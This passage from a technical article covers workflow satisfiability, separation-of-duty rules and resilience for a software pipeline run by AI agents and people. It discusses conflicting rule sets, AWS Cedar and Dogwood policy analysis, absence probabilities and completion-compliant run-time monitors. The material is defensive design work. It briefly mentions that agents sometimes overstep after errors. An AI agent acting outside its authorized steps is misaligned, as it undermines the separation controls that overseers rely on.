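| R1 added | 48 |
| R2 added | 36 |
| R3 added | 16 |
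| R4 added | 4 |
| R5 added | 0 |

With the same authorizations, R4 and R5 leave no valid plan even without R1 to R3. Those three rules eliminated 56 of the 72 plans in the table, but they play no part in the conflict. People will probably ask the operations team to withdraw R5 because work stopped when it took effect, although R5 stopped work only because it happened to come after R4. If operations had adopted R5 before the AI risk group proposed R4, six plans would have remained, and R4 would have stopped work.

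### Minimal conflicting sets

A *minimal conflicting set* is a set of rules that no plan can satisfy together, but that becomes satisfiable if any one of them goes. (People who work on solvers call it a minimal unsatisfiable subset.) A simple deletion procedure finds one:

1. Start with all the rules.
2. Remove one rule and run the check again.
3. If there is still no valid plan, leave that rule out. If there is one, put the rule back.
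4. Continue until every rule has had a turn.

The rules that remain are a minimal conflicting set. One pass is enough because removing a rule never makes a valid plan invalid. If removing a rule early in the pass made the workflow satisfiable, removing it from the smaller set at the end would too.

R1 to R5 contain eight separate constraints, so the procedure takes eight checks. The five constraints in R1 to R3 can all go without producing a valid plan. The other three have to stay:

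- s2 ≁ s1 (the reviewer's model family differs from the writer's)
- s5 ≁ s1 (the deployer's model family differs from the writer's)
- s5 ≠ s2 (the reviewer doesn't deploy)

Model A writes every change, so s2 and s5 need two different principals outside model A, and only b1 qualifies. If the team had tested R5 as a single rule, the procedure would have returned R4 and R5, and the team would not have learned that dropping half of R5 is enough.

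Authorization lists are also rules, so the procedure can test them in the same way. Removing a list means letting any of the five principals perform that step. With the five lists included, the procedure takes 13 checks, and the lists for s1, s2 and s5 join the three constraints in the conflicting set. The team could also repair the workflow by changing who may write, review or deploy, but changing who may run the security check or give approval wouldn't help.

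The procedure finds only one conflicting set, and a workflow may have several. For example, if the team counts all agents with the same operator as one principal, s2 ≠ s1, s5 ≠ s1 and s5 ≠ s2 are each impossible to satisfy on their own, because only agents may write, review or deploy. If the procedure tests the rules in order from R1 to R5, it discards the first two, since s5 ≠ s2 still makes the workflow impossible, and then reports only s5 ≠ s2. Repairing only that rule would leave the workflow impossible to complete, so the team should run the full check again after every repair. Removing a single rule works only if that rule belongs to every minimal conflicting set.

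Some solvers, including Z3, can return a subset of the rules that is unsatisfiable on its own. This subset isn't always minimal, but starting the deletion procedure from it can save many checks in a large workflow.

### Contradictory rules and missing principals

Some conflicts can't be fixed by hiring more people. Crampton and Gutin (2018), in *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability*, describe a quick test for one kind. In this test, two steps are linked if a binding of duty joins them. If a chain of links connects two steps that a separation of duty keeps apart, the workflow is unsatisfiable whoever works there.

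Suppose the company requires whoever deploys a change to undo it if it fails (s5 = s6). Later it adds a rule that whoever wrote the change must undo it (s6 = s1). Together these rules require the writer to deploy the change, which R3 prohibits. Each of the three rules is reasonable, and any two of them are compatible.

Crampton and Gutin also consider companies that sell workflow software without knowing who their customers will assign to each step. Such a company can test its constraints with as many principals as there are steps, each authorized for every step. If no valid plan exists even then, the constraints contradict one another. Otherwise, the workflow could be usable with suitable staff and authorizations.

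R1 to R5 pass this test with five principals from five different model families, so the software team's problem is a shortage of authorized principals. The team can either relax a constraint or authorize another principal.

### What each repair gives up

The table compares four repairs. The last one adds c1, a deployment of a third model, C, which may review and deploy.

| Repair | Valid plans | What is true of every plan |
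| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop s5 ≁ s1 | 2 | The deployer runs the writer's model |
| Drop s5 ≠ s2 | 2 | b1 both reviews and deploys |
| Drop R4 | 6 | The reviewer runs the writer's model |
| Add c1 for s2 and s5 | 8 | All the original constraints hold |

Here, dropping a rule makes what it prohibited compulsory rather than merely permitted, because every remaining plan includes it. Without R4, for example, R5 still requires b1 to deploy and not to review, so the second model A deployment has to review every change. In four of those six plans, b1 also runs the security check.

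Of the three constraints, the deployer's family rule is probably the least harmful to drop. If deployment means running a fixed script on an approved change, the deployer has little to judge, so its blind spots hardly matter. Dropping the rule does more harm if the deployer is supposed to read the test results and decide whether to stop the release.

Dropping s5 ≠ s2 means that a mistake by b1, or a thief with b1's key, could affect both the review and the release, although h1 and h2 still act in between. Dropping R4 leaves the most plans but gives up the second model at the step where somebody examines the code. The benefit of a second model there is modest, but more evidence supports it than supports either half of R5.

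Adding c1 lets the team keep every rule, but the team has to evaluate another model and give another agent access to production. It can avoid granting that access by authorizing c1 only to review. That leaves six plans, and in all of them c1 reviews and b1 deploys. Since c1 would then review every change, the team should first test how many known defects c1 catches.

If the team adds b2, a second copy of model B that may review and deploy, there are again eight valid plans, because R5 requires only that the reviewer and the deployer be different principals. With separate credentials, b2 is a real repair against a stolen key. But the operations team wanted to stop one agent's misjudgment from getting a change through two steps. For that purpose b2 is mostly a nominal repair, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, though a fresh session may catch a random lapse. In four of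 the eight plans, b2 reviews while b1 checks security and deploys, so model B performs three of the five steps.

A team can detect a repair that is only nominal by restating the rule in terms of the risk and recounting the plans. Requiring the reviewer and deployer to come from different model families (s5 ≁ s2) eliminates all eight plans with b2 but none of the eight with c1.

### Looking for better authorizations

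The team could also keep every constraint and ask which authorizations would make the workflow possible. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016) study a general form of this question in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*. They start with a set of constraints and a *base authorization relation*, which lists every authorization the organization would be willing to grant. A valid policy grants only authorizations from that list, authorizes at least one principal for every resource (here, every step), and satisfies all the constraints.

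The decision version of the problem is to determine whether a valid policy exists. The optimization version is to find the best one, by whatever measure the organization chooses. If a policy must give each step exactly one principal, it is a plan, and the decision version becomes the workflow satisfiability problem. The organization could instead require at least two principals for every step.

In the software example, a useful measure of a repair is the number of new authorizations it requires. The five principals and five steps make 25 possible authorizations, of which the team has granted 12. Seven of the other 13 would make the workflow satisfiable if granted alone.

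| New authorization | Valid plans under R1 to R5 |
| --- | --- |
| b1 may write | 2 |
| h1 may write | 8 |
| h2 may write | 14 |
| h1 may review | 4 |
| h2 may review | 6 |
| h1 may deploy | 2 |
| h2 may deploy | 2 |

Letting h2 write code gives the most plans, but in 10 of the 14, h2 both writes and approves the change. None of the five layers prohibits this. The lists had prevented it because only agents could write and only people could approve. Extending a list can therefore remove a protection that nobody wrote down. If the team first adds s4 ≠ s1, so that the approver can't be the writer, letting h2 write leaves four plans.

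The number of plans is a poor measure of a repair's quality because it mostly reflects how much choice the team has in assigning the work. A team that doesn't want people to write code can leave those authorizations out of the base relation, which reduces the candidates to five.

Trying every policy becomes impractical as workflows grow, because n principals and k steps allow 2^(nk) sets of authorizations. A computer can search the software team's roughly 33.6 million sets, but 100 principals and 10 steps allow 2^1,000. Testing one new authorization at a time takes much less computation and is often sufficient.

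Bergé and colleagues' constraints apply to the policy itself as well as to individual runs. A *static* separation of duty prohibits anyone from being authorized for both steps, while a *dynamic* one allows this as long as different principals perform the steps in each run. The rules in the software example are dynamic, so a1 may be authorized both to write and to review.

To make R1 to R3 static, the team could let only a1 write, only a2 and b1 review or deploy, only h1 check security and only h2 approve. Every assignment this allows is valid, so no run could get stuck because of an unlucky choice. However, the static version is less flexible. It allows only 4 of the 16 plans that R1 to R3 permit in their dynamic form, and a2 could not write a change when a1 is busy.

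### Constraints that never take effect

Removing constraints that can't be violated under the current authorizations makes conflicts easier to understand and doesn't change the result of the check. A separation-of-duty constraint can be removed if the authorization lists for its two steps don't overlap. The lists for s1 and s3 don't overlap, so s3 ≠ s1 always holds.

Other constraints follow from stronger ones. R4 implies R1, and the deployer's family rule in R5 implies the constraint s5 ≠ s1 in R3, because principals from different model families are different principals.

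The general test for redundancy replaces a constraint with its negation and keeps the others. If no valid plan remains, the constraint is redundant. The team should run this test only on a satisfiable workflow, since every constraint passes when there are no valid plans. It should also remove constraints one at a time, because two constraints may each be redundant only while the other is present. Once the team has added c1, three of the eight constraints are redundant, and the other five still allow exactly eight plans.

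However, the team should remove these constraints only from the solver's input and keep them in the policy, because a later repair may bring them back into effect. For example, if b1 gets permission to write, s3 ≠ s1 stops b1 from checking the security of its own code. Without that constraint there would be six plans instead of two, and b1 would check its own code in the extra four. Similarly, if somebody deletes R1 as redundant and the team later drops R4, there will be 12 valid plans, and in half of them a model A deployment reviews its own change.

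### What Cedar Analysis and AgentCore can detect

Commercial tools check for conflicts between access rules. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing authorization policies. A `permit` policy allows certain requests, and a `forbid` policy blocks them. Cedar denies by default any request that no `permit` policy covers, and it also denies a request when both kinds of policy apply.

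AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from June 2025, presents a toolkit that translates policies into formulas describing every request they could allow. A solver then searches for problems of four kinds:

- A `permit` has no effect because another one already allows the same requests.
- A `permit` has conditions that no request can meet.
- A `forbid` blocks everything that a `permit` allows.
- The policies together block every request for some type of action.

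Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents, uses this analysis. Its gateway, which sits between agents and their tools, checks each tool call against the policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from May 2026, describes a refund policy with an impossible condition. It requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because whoever wrote it used "and" instead of "or". In another example, one policy allows gold customers refunds below $100, but a second cancels it by blocking gold and platinum customers from refunds below $500.

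The analysis covers the whole set of policies, so it can find conflicts between rules with different owners. By default, AgentCore refuses to create a policy if the analysis finds a problem, which is better than discovering the conflict when an agent gets stuck.

But the analysis covers only one request at a time. The software team could write its 12 authorizations as Cedar policies, and the tool would correctly find that every step has someone authorized to perform it. It couldn't detect the conflict between R4 and R5, because the policies have no record of who performed earlier steps. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy's only context is the input to the current tool call.

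A team could make the writer's and reviewer's names inputs to the deployment tool, so that Cedar policies could express R5. The analysis would still miss the conflict, because the policies would allow some deployment requests, such as b1 deploying a change that a1 wrote and a2 reviewed. It can't detect that R4 prevents such a change from ever reaching deployment. The agent making the call would also supply the names, and could get them wrong.

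When a team changes its authorization lists, the toolkit can still compare the old and new policies and report, for each action, whether the new set allows more requests, fewer, the same ones or a different mix. After authorizing c1 only to review, the team could confirm that the change hadn't also made deployment more permissive.

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to require one action before another or make two actions mutually exclusive. A team could use the second pattern to stop b1 from deploying a change it has reviewed.

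These rules can check only part of a workflow's history. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that two identities have separate histories even if they use the same session ID, and that the history goes back at most 24 hours. If a1 and b1 have separate identities, a rule about b1's request can't depend on a1's actions. The caller also chooses the session ID, so b1 could review in one session and deploy in another. A rule also can't require approval from two different parties, because AgentCore's `count` operator counts events, not distinct principals.

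Including Dogwood's conditions on past actions in a policy set also rules out the automated reasoning that makes Cedar useful for finding conflicts, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a simpler validation, which checks that a policy is well formed and uses names that exist.

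Two of AWS's example policies show how a conflict could get past that validation. One permits a transfer only if the agent retrieved the transaction history within the last five minutes, and the other forbids a transfer within two minutes of requesting that history. An agent under both rules has to make the transfer between about two and five minutes after getting the history. If somebody lengthened the two minutes to ten, both policies would still be well formed, but the permission would normally expire before the prohibition did, and transfers would stop.

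According to InfoQ, Dogwood's roadmap includes rules about what must eventually happen and policies for handoffs between agents. For now, a team using AgentCore has to run its own satisfiability check whenever it changes a rule that connects two steps.

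## Planning for absent reviewers

A repaired workflow has a valid plan, but the principals assigned in it may be unavailable when the work arrives. People fall ill or go on leave, and agents lose access to the model they run on. Holderer, Carmona and Müller, in *Security-Sensitive Tackling of Obstructed Workflow Executions*, point out that access rules and separation constraints already limit each task to a few people, so an ordinary absence can leave nobody who is allowed to do it.

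Under R1 to R4, the software team needs b1, h1 and h2, because all four valid plans include them. If a1 or a2 is absent, one valid plan remains, in which the other writes the change and b1 reviews and deploys it.

This isn't visible in the authorization lists. Bergé and colleagues suggest modelling resilience by requiring a minimum number of authorized principals for each resource. The software team would pass with a minimum of two, since every step has at least two names on its list. However, the constraints can rule out the spares. b1 may run security checks, but not on a change it has reviewed, and h1 may approve changes, but not after checking them.

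### How often the team would be blocked

Suppose each principal is available for 95% of runs, independently of the others, and is either present or absent for the whole run. Under R1 to R4, a run needs b1, h1, h2 and at least one of a1 and a2. The chance that a valid plan exists is

0.95³ × (1 − 0.05²) = 0.857 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.855.

About 14.5% of runs are therefore blocked, or one in seven, although each principal misses only one run in twenty.

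Under R1 to R5 with c1 added (the third model's deployment, which may review and deploy), every plan needs both b1 and c1, because one has to review and the other has to deploy. It also needs one writer and one person. If either person is away, c1 can review, b1 can run the security check and deploy, and the remaining person can approve. The chance of a valid plan is

0.95² × (1 − 0.05²)² = 0.9025 × 0.995 ≈ 0.898.

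If the team adds c1 but drops R5, the figure is 98.4%. One person is enough when b1 and c1 are both available, and both people are needed when only one of b1 and c1 is available, which gives (0.9025 × 0.9975 + 0.095 × 0.9025) × 0.9975. With c1, R5 increases the share of blocked runs from about one in sixty to one in ten. The operations team should probably see that increase before deciding whether to keep the rule.

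### When absences share a cause

Reviewers' absences are often not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. An outage at model A's provider stops both a1 and a2, and a public holiday can make both h1 and h2 unavailable.

Coinciding absences raise availability when the workflow needs both principals and lower it when either can replace the other. Suppose h1 and h2 are always away at the same time, still for 5% of runs. Under R1 to R4, the workflow needs both of them, so availability rises from 85.5% to 90.0%. Under R1 to R5 with c1, either person would have been enough, so availability falls from 89.8% to 85.5%, which is now lower than under R1 to R4.

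The table compares some designs when all deployments of a model fail together. Each model is out for 5% of runs, and the people's absences are still independent. Agent d1 runs a fourth model, and b2 is a second copy of model B. Both are allowed to review and deploy.

| Design | Single absences that block it | Independent absences | Model-wide outages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 to R4 | b1, h1, h2 | 85.5% | 81.5% |
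| R1 to R4 with c1 | None | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| R1 to R5 with c1 | b1, c1 | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| R1 to R5 with c1 and b2 | None | 98.4% | 90.0% |
| R1 to R5 with c1 and d1 | None | 98.4% | 93.7% |

If agents are absent independently of one another, b2 is as good a spare as d1. But if model B goes down, b2 is unavailable too, which leaves c1 as the only available agent outside model A, and R5 requires two. If model A goes down, adding reviewers doesn't help, because only model A may write.

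An average of 95% also doesn't show how long absences last. Five percent of a year is about 18 days, which could be scattered hours or one long stretch. If a provider withdraws model B for good, R1 to R4 block every change until the team has approved a replacement. So it's worth listing the likely causes of absence as well as calculating an average, then rerunning the satisfiability check for each cause with everyone it would affect removed. The software team would need a handful of checks.

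### Absences during a run

So far, we have assumed that everyone present at the start stays to the end. Wang and Li defined three kinds of resilience, according to when absences happen and whether people come back. In each, t is the number of absences the workflow must tolerate.

| Kind | Absences | Typical run | Complexity of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | Up to t principals, all before the start | Fifteen minutes | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
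| Decremental | Up to t in total, before or during the run, with no returns | One day | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamic | Up to t at any one time, with returns | One step per day | PSPACE-complete |

A workflow is statically resilient if, for every set of up to t principals, it has a valid plan that uses none of them. Wang and Li define the other two kinds, decremental and dynamic resilience, as games. Player 1 assigns the work, and Player 2 represents whatever makes principals unavailable. In each round, Player 2 removes some principals, and Player 1 then assigns one ready step to a principal who is still available. Player 1 loses if an assignment breaks a rule or no principals are left, and wins once every step has been assigned. In the decremental game, removed principals stay out, and Player 2 can remove at most t over the whole game. In the dynamic game, all principals return after each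 round, and Player 2 can remove up to t in every round. In both games, the workflow is resilient if Player 1 can win however Player 2 plays.

In Wang and Li's example, a workflow has two steps that different people must perform. Alice may perform either step, Bob only the first and Carl only the second. If Alice performs the first step and Carl then leaves, nobody may perform the second. If Bob performs the first step, either Alice or Carl can perform the second. Player 1 therefore wins the decremental game with t = 1 by starting with Bob. If Player 2 removes Bob at once, Alice can perform the first step and Carl the second, because Player 2 has no removals left. Player 1 loses the dynamic game because Player 2 can remove Bob in the first round and Carl in the second.

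Dynamic resilience implies decremental resilience, which implies static resilience, but not the other way round. For example, a workflow with a binding-of-duty rule can have static resilience without decremental resilience. If whoever deploys a change must also undo it, and that agent drops out in between, nobody else may undo the change, however many agents are authorized. Wang and Li suggest either avoiding such rules where resilience to mid-workflow absences matters or letting somebody act for the absent agent.

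Under R1 to R5 with c1 and d1, the software team has static and decremental resilience to one absence, but not dynamic resilience. If b1 is away on the day of the security check, h1 has to run it, and if h2 is then away on the day of the approval, nobody is allowed to approve. A third approver would solve this. Player 1 must assign a step in every round of the game, but a real team could wait a day for h2, so a workflow that fails the dynamic test may be slow rather than impossible to complete.

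### How hard the checks are

Static resilience is easy to check for one absence. The team removes each principal in turn and reruns the satisfiability check, which takes five runs in the original software example. To check for t absences, the team only has to try sets of exactly t principals, because a workflow that can be completed with any t principals absent can also be completed with fewer absent. But the number of sets grows quickly with t. A company with 100 principals has 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five.

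Wang and Li proved that the static check is NP-hard, because with t = 0 it is the WSP, but they left its exact difficulty open. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* settled the question by proving that the check is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class involve deciding whether, for every choice of one thing, some choice of another works, in this case whether every set of absences leaves a valid plan.

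The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a traveller can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home, whichever half of the map's vulnerable roads close. Each town and each safe road is represented by t + 1 interchangeable principals, so t absences can't eliminate it, while each vulnerable road is represented by only one. A valid plan then corresponds to a round trip on the roads that remain open.

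A SAT solver looks for one choice that works, so the static check probably can't be translated compactly into a single SAT problem. The same paper recommends answer-set programming, a kind of logic programming that suits problems with this extra layer, and provides encodings that run on an existing solver.

The two games are harder because their layers alternate at every step. Player 1 needs an answer to every possible absence before the first step, then before the second, and so on. This makes both checks PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

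*Results in Workflow Resiliency* also defines a milder game, *one-shot resiliency*, in which Player 2 can remove principals at any time but only once. Checking for it is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level above the static check and probably well below PSPACE. Player 1 learns nothing new until the removal and can follow one fixed plan until then, so the check must find a plan that leaves the remaining steps statically resilient at every point. With t = 1, this is the same as decremental resilience because Player 2 can remove only one principal. A team worried about losing one principal halfway through can use this simpler check.

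*The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) presents an algorithm for all three of Wang and Li's kinds of resiliency. It is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of steps k plus t, if the constraints are user-independent. For every way of grouping the steps, the algorithm keeps at most k + t authorized principals per group. A group with k + t principals still has at least k after t absences, which is enough to give every group its own principal. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* argues that t may not be small, because if 5% of the staff can be away, t grows with the company.

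The algorithm's proof also has a gap. It replaces each game with the question of whether a valid plan exists for every possible sequence of absences, which lets the planner know the sequence in advance. Suppose the same person must perform two steps, three people are authorized for both, and one of the three is away at each step. A planner who knew the absences in advance could always pick someone present for both steps, but a real planner can't guarantee this, because whoever takes the first step may be away for the second. The proof therefore works for static resilience but not for the two games.

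### Measuring the degree of resilience

In 2014, Mace, Morisset and van Moorsel argued that a yes-or-no answer is of limited use to somebody deciding whether to train another reviewer. They proposed measuring how resilient a workflow is, using Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* agrees with the aim but objects that their method requires a lot of computation. It also seems to treat every set of absentees as equally likely, so that full attendance is no more probable than the absence of one particular group.

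The alternative in that paper separates known absences from chance ones. The planner excludes people whose calendars show they will be away. Everyone else has a probability of absence, estimated from past attendance. The sum of these probabilities over a plan's steps is the expected number of steps that nobody performs, and the plan's chance of finishing is at least one minus that sum. In the paper's purchasing example, people are absent between 1% and 7% of the time, and the best plan that respects every constraint has at least an 86% chance of finishing. Allowing one broken constraint raises that minimum to 90%.

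This applies to a plan the team fixes in advance. In the software example, five steps at 5% each guarantee completion in only 75% of runs. If absences last the whole run, the exact figure is 77.4% for a plan with five different principals and 81.5% for one in which b1 also deploys. If the team instead waits to see who is available before choosing a plan, it can finish 85.5% of runs. Assigning the work late therefore gains at least four percentage points without changing the rules or the staff.

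*Results in Workflow Resiliency* defends the yes-or-no tests, provided a team uses several of them. A workflow might survive three absences before the start but only one during the run, and a designer learns more by knowing both. Worst-case tests are also the right ones if somebody might disable an agent on purpose, since an attacker won't choose a target at random.

### More reviewers, deputies, delegation or waiting

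The most direct remedy is to authorize more principals, as with c1 and d1. Each added principal needs testing, credentials and maintenance, and has standing access even when nobody needs it.

A deputy has permission only while a named principal is away. Under R1 to R4, a deputy h3 who can only approve raises availability from 85.5% to 89.8%, assuming independent absences. If h3 can also run the security check, any two of the three people are enough and availability rises to 94.1%. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from b1, so a second human deputy would add little.

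The team has to define "away" carefully. If the system calls in the deputy whenever b1 fails to respond, anyone who can overload b1 can choose who reviews the change. A deputy who seldom reviews may also be out of practice or, if it is an agent, running on old instructions.

Delegation means that the absent principal passes the permission to somebody else. Holderer and colleagues identify two weaknesses in its usual form. The principal has to be available to delegate, so it doesn't work when someone suddenly falls ill (or when an agent's provider is down), and people who collude can misuse it. For example, h2 could delegate approval to h1, who has just run the security check. If the system records h2 as the approver, R3 appears to hold although h1 did both jobs. The constraints should therefore apply to whoever actually performs the step.

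Delegation can also bypass protections that exist only in the authorization lists, such as the one that keeps agents from approving changes. Holderer and colleagues consider *auto-delegation* promising, though it was only a first concept when they wrote. It uses qualifications set in advance to identify who can take over, so nobody has to be present to delegate. *Enhancing Workflow Systems Resiliency by Using Delegation and Priority Concepts* (El Bakkali, 2013) combines delegation with priorities for workflows that run out of authorized users.

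Waiting gives up no protection and is often good enough. If availability were independent from day to day, R1 to R4 would block the team on 14.5% of days, but the chance of a block lasting through two given consecutive days would be only 2.1%, and through three only 0.3%. However, holidays keep reviewers away for days at a time, and a withdrawn model is permanently unavailable. An urgent security fix may not be able to wait even a day. A sensible compromise is to set a time limit based on how urgent the change is, and call in a deputy if the reviewer is still absent when it expires.

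### Whether wider authorizations weaken the rule

Most of these remedies face a serious objection. Organizations keep authorization lists short because every name they add is another account to steal and another person to persuade. Under R1 to R4, only h1 and h2 together can get a bad change through the security check and the approval. If h3 is authorized for both steps, any two of the three can do it. A writer may also learn which reviewer is lenient and wait for that reviewer's shift.

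Two different people still have to act in every run, so the separation remains. The quality of their judgment can fall, though, because the protection is only as good as the weakest pair on the lists. The objection is therefore strongest when a team adds whoever is free, and much weaker when the new reviewer has passed the same test on known defects as the old ones. Letting the system choose the reviewer, rather than the writer, also makes it harder for the writer to get a lenient one.

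A short list is also risky, because a team that can't release one change in seven will be tempted to exempt itself from a rule altogether, and a standing exemption weakens safety more than using a qualified deputy does. If nobody else is qualified, it's probably better to keep the list short and accept the delays while someone trains for the role.

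## Enforcing the rules at run time without dead ends

Even when nobody is absent, a satisfiable workflow can get stuck if the software checks each request only against the steps already done. Suppose the software team works under R1 to R4 and, to save time, lets the security check start before the review. Then a1 writes a change, and b1 takes the security check. This breaks no rule, because b1 is authorized and didn't write the change. But a2 runs the same model as a1, so R4 leaves b1 as the only possible reviewer, and R2 prohibits b1 from doing both the review and the security check. As a result, nobody is allowed to review the change, although the workflow had four valid plans when the run began.

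The remedy is a *monitor*, software that receives every request to perform a step and grants it only if a valid plan would still exist afterwards. The table shows one run step by step.

| Request | Breaks a rule at once? | Valid plans left if granted | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 writes | No | 2 | Granted |
| b1 runs the security check | No | 0 | Refused |
| h1 runs the security check | No | 2 | Granted |
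| a2 reviews | Yes, R4 | 0 | Refused |
| b1 reviews | No | 2 | Granted |
| h2 approves | No | 2 | Granted |
| a2 deploys | No | 1 | Granted |

Ordinary checking would have given the same answers except in the second row, where it would have let b1 run the check. b1 may take the refusal for a fault, since it is on the list and has broken no rule. Agents sometimes overstep after ordinary errors, so the refusal message should include the reason (b1 is needed for the review) and who can run the check instead.

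### Checking again at every request

Crampton described a monitor of this kind in the 2005 paper on purchase orders. For each request, it checks whether the principal is authorized for the step, whether the request breaks a constraint given what has already happened, and whether the workflow can still be completed afterwards. A monitor that enforces only the first two conditions is "enforcement compliant", and one that enforces all three is "completion compliant".

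To answer the third question, the monitor treats the half-finished run as a new workflow in which the only principal authorized for each completed step is the one who performed it. It also limits the requested step to the principal requesting it, then runs the satisfiability check. When b1 asks to perform the security check, s1 is limited to a1 and s3 to b1, and the satisfiability check finds no valid plan.

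If a valid plan exists at the start and the monitor grants only requests that leave a valid plan available, then one exists after every step. The principal whom that plan assigns to the next step can always get permission, so the rules never halt the run. The run can still stall if that principal is absent or never asks.

The published version did not meet this guarantee because it relied on Crampton's faulty satisfiability algorithm, which would have caught b1's request but missed some other dead ends. The design works with any correct satisfiability check.

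The monitor doesn't have to compute anything beforehand, and it stores only who has done what. Crampton preferred this to listing every valid plan in advance, as Bertino and colleagues had done, because the lists grow so fast. In one five-step example, the number of valid plans rose from 10 with four people to about 1.27 million with 32. The monitor must, however, run a satisfiability check at every request. For a workflow as small as the software team's, the check takes a tiny fraction of the time an agent needs to review anything.

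### Preparing the answers in advance

For larger workflows, a check at every request could be too slow. Crampton, Huth and Kuo, in *Authorization Enforcement in Workflows*, compared two ways of doing more of the work beforehand. One stores all the valid plans in a compact diagram that the monitor can query quickly. The other divides the steps and principals into groups, so that any principal in a group may take any step in that group without making the workflow impossible to complete. The monitor then only has to check that the principal and step are in the same group.

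For the software team, one such division assigns writing to a1 and a2, reviewing and deploying to b1, the security check to h1 and approval to h2. It covers two of the four valid plans, and no run can reach a dead end. However, if a1 writes the change and a2 asks to deploy it, the monitor denies the request, even though granting it would do no harm.

The researchers tested both methods on random workflows with as many steps as principals, and stopped any computation after 20 minutes. When every principal was authorized for every step, the diagram method failed beyond 20 steps, while the grouping method still worked with 150. With half of all possible authorizations, the grouping method consistently failed beyond 230 steps. These are very large workflows, but the tests ran on a dual-core desktop processor, and a team might accept a long computation if it only has to run once.

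*Automated Synthesis of Run-time Monitors to Enforce Authorization Policies in Business Processes* (Bertolissi, dos Santos and Ranise, 2015) describes a monitor that avoids needless refusals. Before any run starts, a model checker (a program that explores every state a system can reach) works backwards from the finished workflow to find every state from which the workflow can still be completed. It uses variables in place of named people, so one result covers any number of people. A translator turns this result into database rules. At each request, the monitor combines those rules with the current authorization lists and the history of the run, and grants the request if and only if it is permitted and the workflow can still be completed afterwards.

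In the paper's example, an employee asks to submit a trip request and has permission to do so. The monitor refuses because someone else would then have to book the flight, and only this employee may book it. Since the precomputed part contains no authorization lists, the company can hire another booker without running the model checker again.

Preparation time rises steeply with the number of steps. On a laptop, it took a few seconds for workflows of up to five steps, about a minute for six and two and a half hours for seven. Bertolissi and colleagues therefore split longer workflows into parts of five steps, prepared each part separately and joined the results. With this method they could handle workflows of up to 500 steps. The median time to answer was under a second for workflows of up to 200 steps and about 1.6 seconds for larger ones.

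Splitting seems to weaken the guarantee, though. As the paper describes it, the rules for each part ensure only that the part itself can be finished, and constraints between parts apply only when the later step comes up. If the trip request and the flight booking were in different parts, the monitor could let the only person who can book the flight submit the request, leaving no one allowed to book it. The experiments measured speed and counted refusals, but the paper does not report whether every run finished. A team that splits a workflow should therefore keep steps that compete for the same few people in one part.

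The first version handled only separation and binding of duty. In *On Run-time Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Security-Sensitive Workflows*, Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) show how to add counting constraints, limits on access to data, and relations such as "from a different department", which would cover R4. They built their tool, Cerberus, into SAP's workflow software, but the paper gives no timings for the new constraints. Each run has its own monitor, so a rule that spans several runs, such as a limit on how many of a1's changes b1 may review in a week, would need a central record that every monitor checks.

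A monitor can also run outside the workflow software. Dos Santos's *Automatic Techniques for the Synthesis and Assisted Deployment of Security Policies* presents a second tool, Aegis, which intercepts requests to existing web applications. A gateway between agents and their tools could do the same, provided it records which principal performed each earlier step.

### Keeping every branch open

A run can lose options without getting stuck. Suppose a company registers an insurance claim and then either pays or rejects it. Ann is allowed to do all three jobs, Ben is only allowed to register claims, and whoever registers a claim is not allowed to pay it. If Ann registers the claim, nobody can pay it. The run can still finish, but the company has to reject the claim because of who registered it.

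Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012), in *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, call it an *obstruction* when the workflow allows a next step but the rules leave nobody to perform it. Their enforcement must never permit an unauthorized action and must also leave open every path the workflow itself allows. In the insurance example, Ben would have to register every claim. This requirement is stricter than Crampton's third question, which requires only one remaining path.

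Deciding whether such enforcement exists is NP-hard, and the exact method's running time is doubly exponential in the number of people and constraints. Basin and colleagues therefore offer an approximation that tries to assign one person to each step, including the steps on every branch. If it succeeds, the monitor can prevent obstruction just by holding people to that assignment. The approximation can fail even when a more flexible scheme would have worked. On a five-step loan workflow, the computation took about 200 milliseconds, half of it network communication, and tests with up to 50 people took only slightly longer.

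They also give a test that needs no solver. If the largest number of separation rules on any step is smaller than the length of the shortest authorization list, obstruction-free enforcement exists. Each earlier step can rule out at most one name on a list, so at least one name is always left. So when separation rules are the only constraints, a team that passes the test can check rules one at a time, without a monitor that looks ahead, and no run will get stuck. The software team fails the test because its security check has three separation rules and only two authorized principals.

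Basin and colleagues also handle loops, which the basic definition of a workflow leaves out. They mark *release points*, where a constraint stops applying to earlier steps. Suppose a1 writes a change, the reviewer sends it back, and a2 reworks it. Without a release point, both count as writers, so R3 bars them from deploying the change and only b1 is left. With a release point at the rework, only a2 counts as the writer. This makes a1 available to deploy the change, but it may still be mostly a1's work. A release point is therefore safe only where little of the earlier work survives.

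### When the steps aren't fixed in advance

Many workflows have optional steps. Crampton mentions purchase orders that need approval only above $10,000. In an agent workflow, a planner (a model that determines what work a task needs) may add, split or skip steps during the run.

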